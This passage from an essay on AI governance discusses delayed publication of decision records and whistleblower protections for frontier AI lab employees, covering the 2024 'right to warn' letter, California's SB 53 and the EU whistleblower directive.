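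Later publication is also useless if officials have destroyed the records, so an independent custodian should hold a copy from the beginning. The reasons for a decision and the dangerous method need separate publication dates. An institution may have to keep the method secret for decades, but it can usually publish its reasons, the objections and the name of the person responsible for the decision much sooner. If it waits to release everything together, those responsible may have retired, leaving the public no practical way to hold them to account.

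### Protected whistleblowing

A register shows only what the institution chose to record, so employees also need a safe way to report what it left out. On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as the "right to warn" letter. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reported that some signed anonymously, and that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell added their names. The employees wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

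They asked the companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
2. To provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks publicly after other processes have failed.

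The employees accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. It also said it had to protect confidential technology from malicious actors. That concern is reasonable, but when the company runs the hotline, it is both the actor that must explain its conduct and the forum that judges the explanation.

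California's SB 53 has since met part of the letter's demands. It protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

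The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. An engineer who discovers a danger but has no safety duties must rely on more general laws, which mostly concern illegal conduct.

European law goes further on public disclosure. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. Employees can stay protected after going public if they first reported the breach to the authorities and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the letter's fourth demand, but it applies only to breaches of the law. The directive also leaves the rules on classified information in place, so it would offer little protection to someone who revealed a classified finding.

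Strict secrecy can also make an anonymous reporting channel useless. If only six people know about a withheld result, their employer will know that any report about it came from one of those six. Letting employees report directly to an outside body can help, but only if that body investigates without revealing which project the complaint came from. This would be easier if the body already inspected several projects at random each year, because an inspection would not show that anyone had complained.
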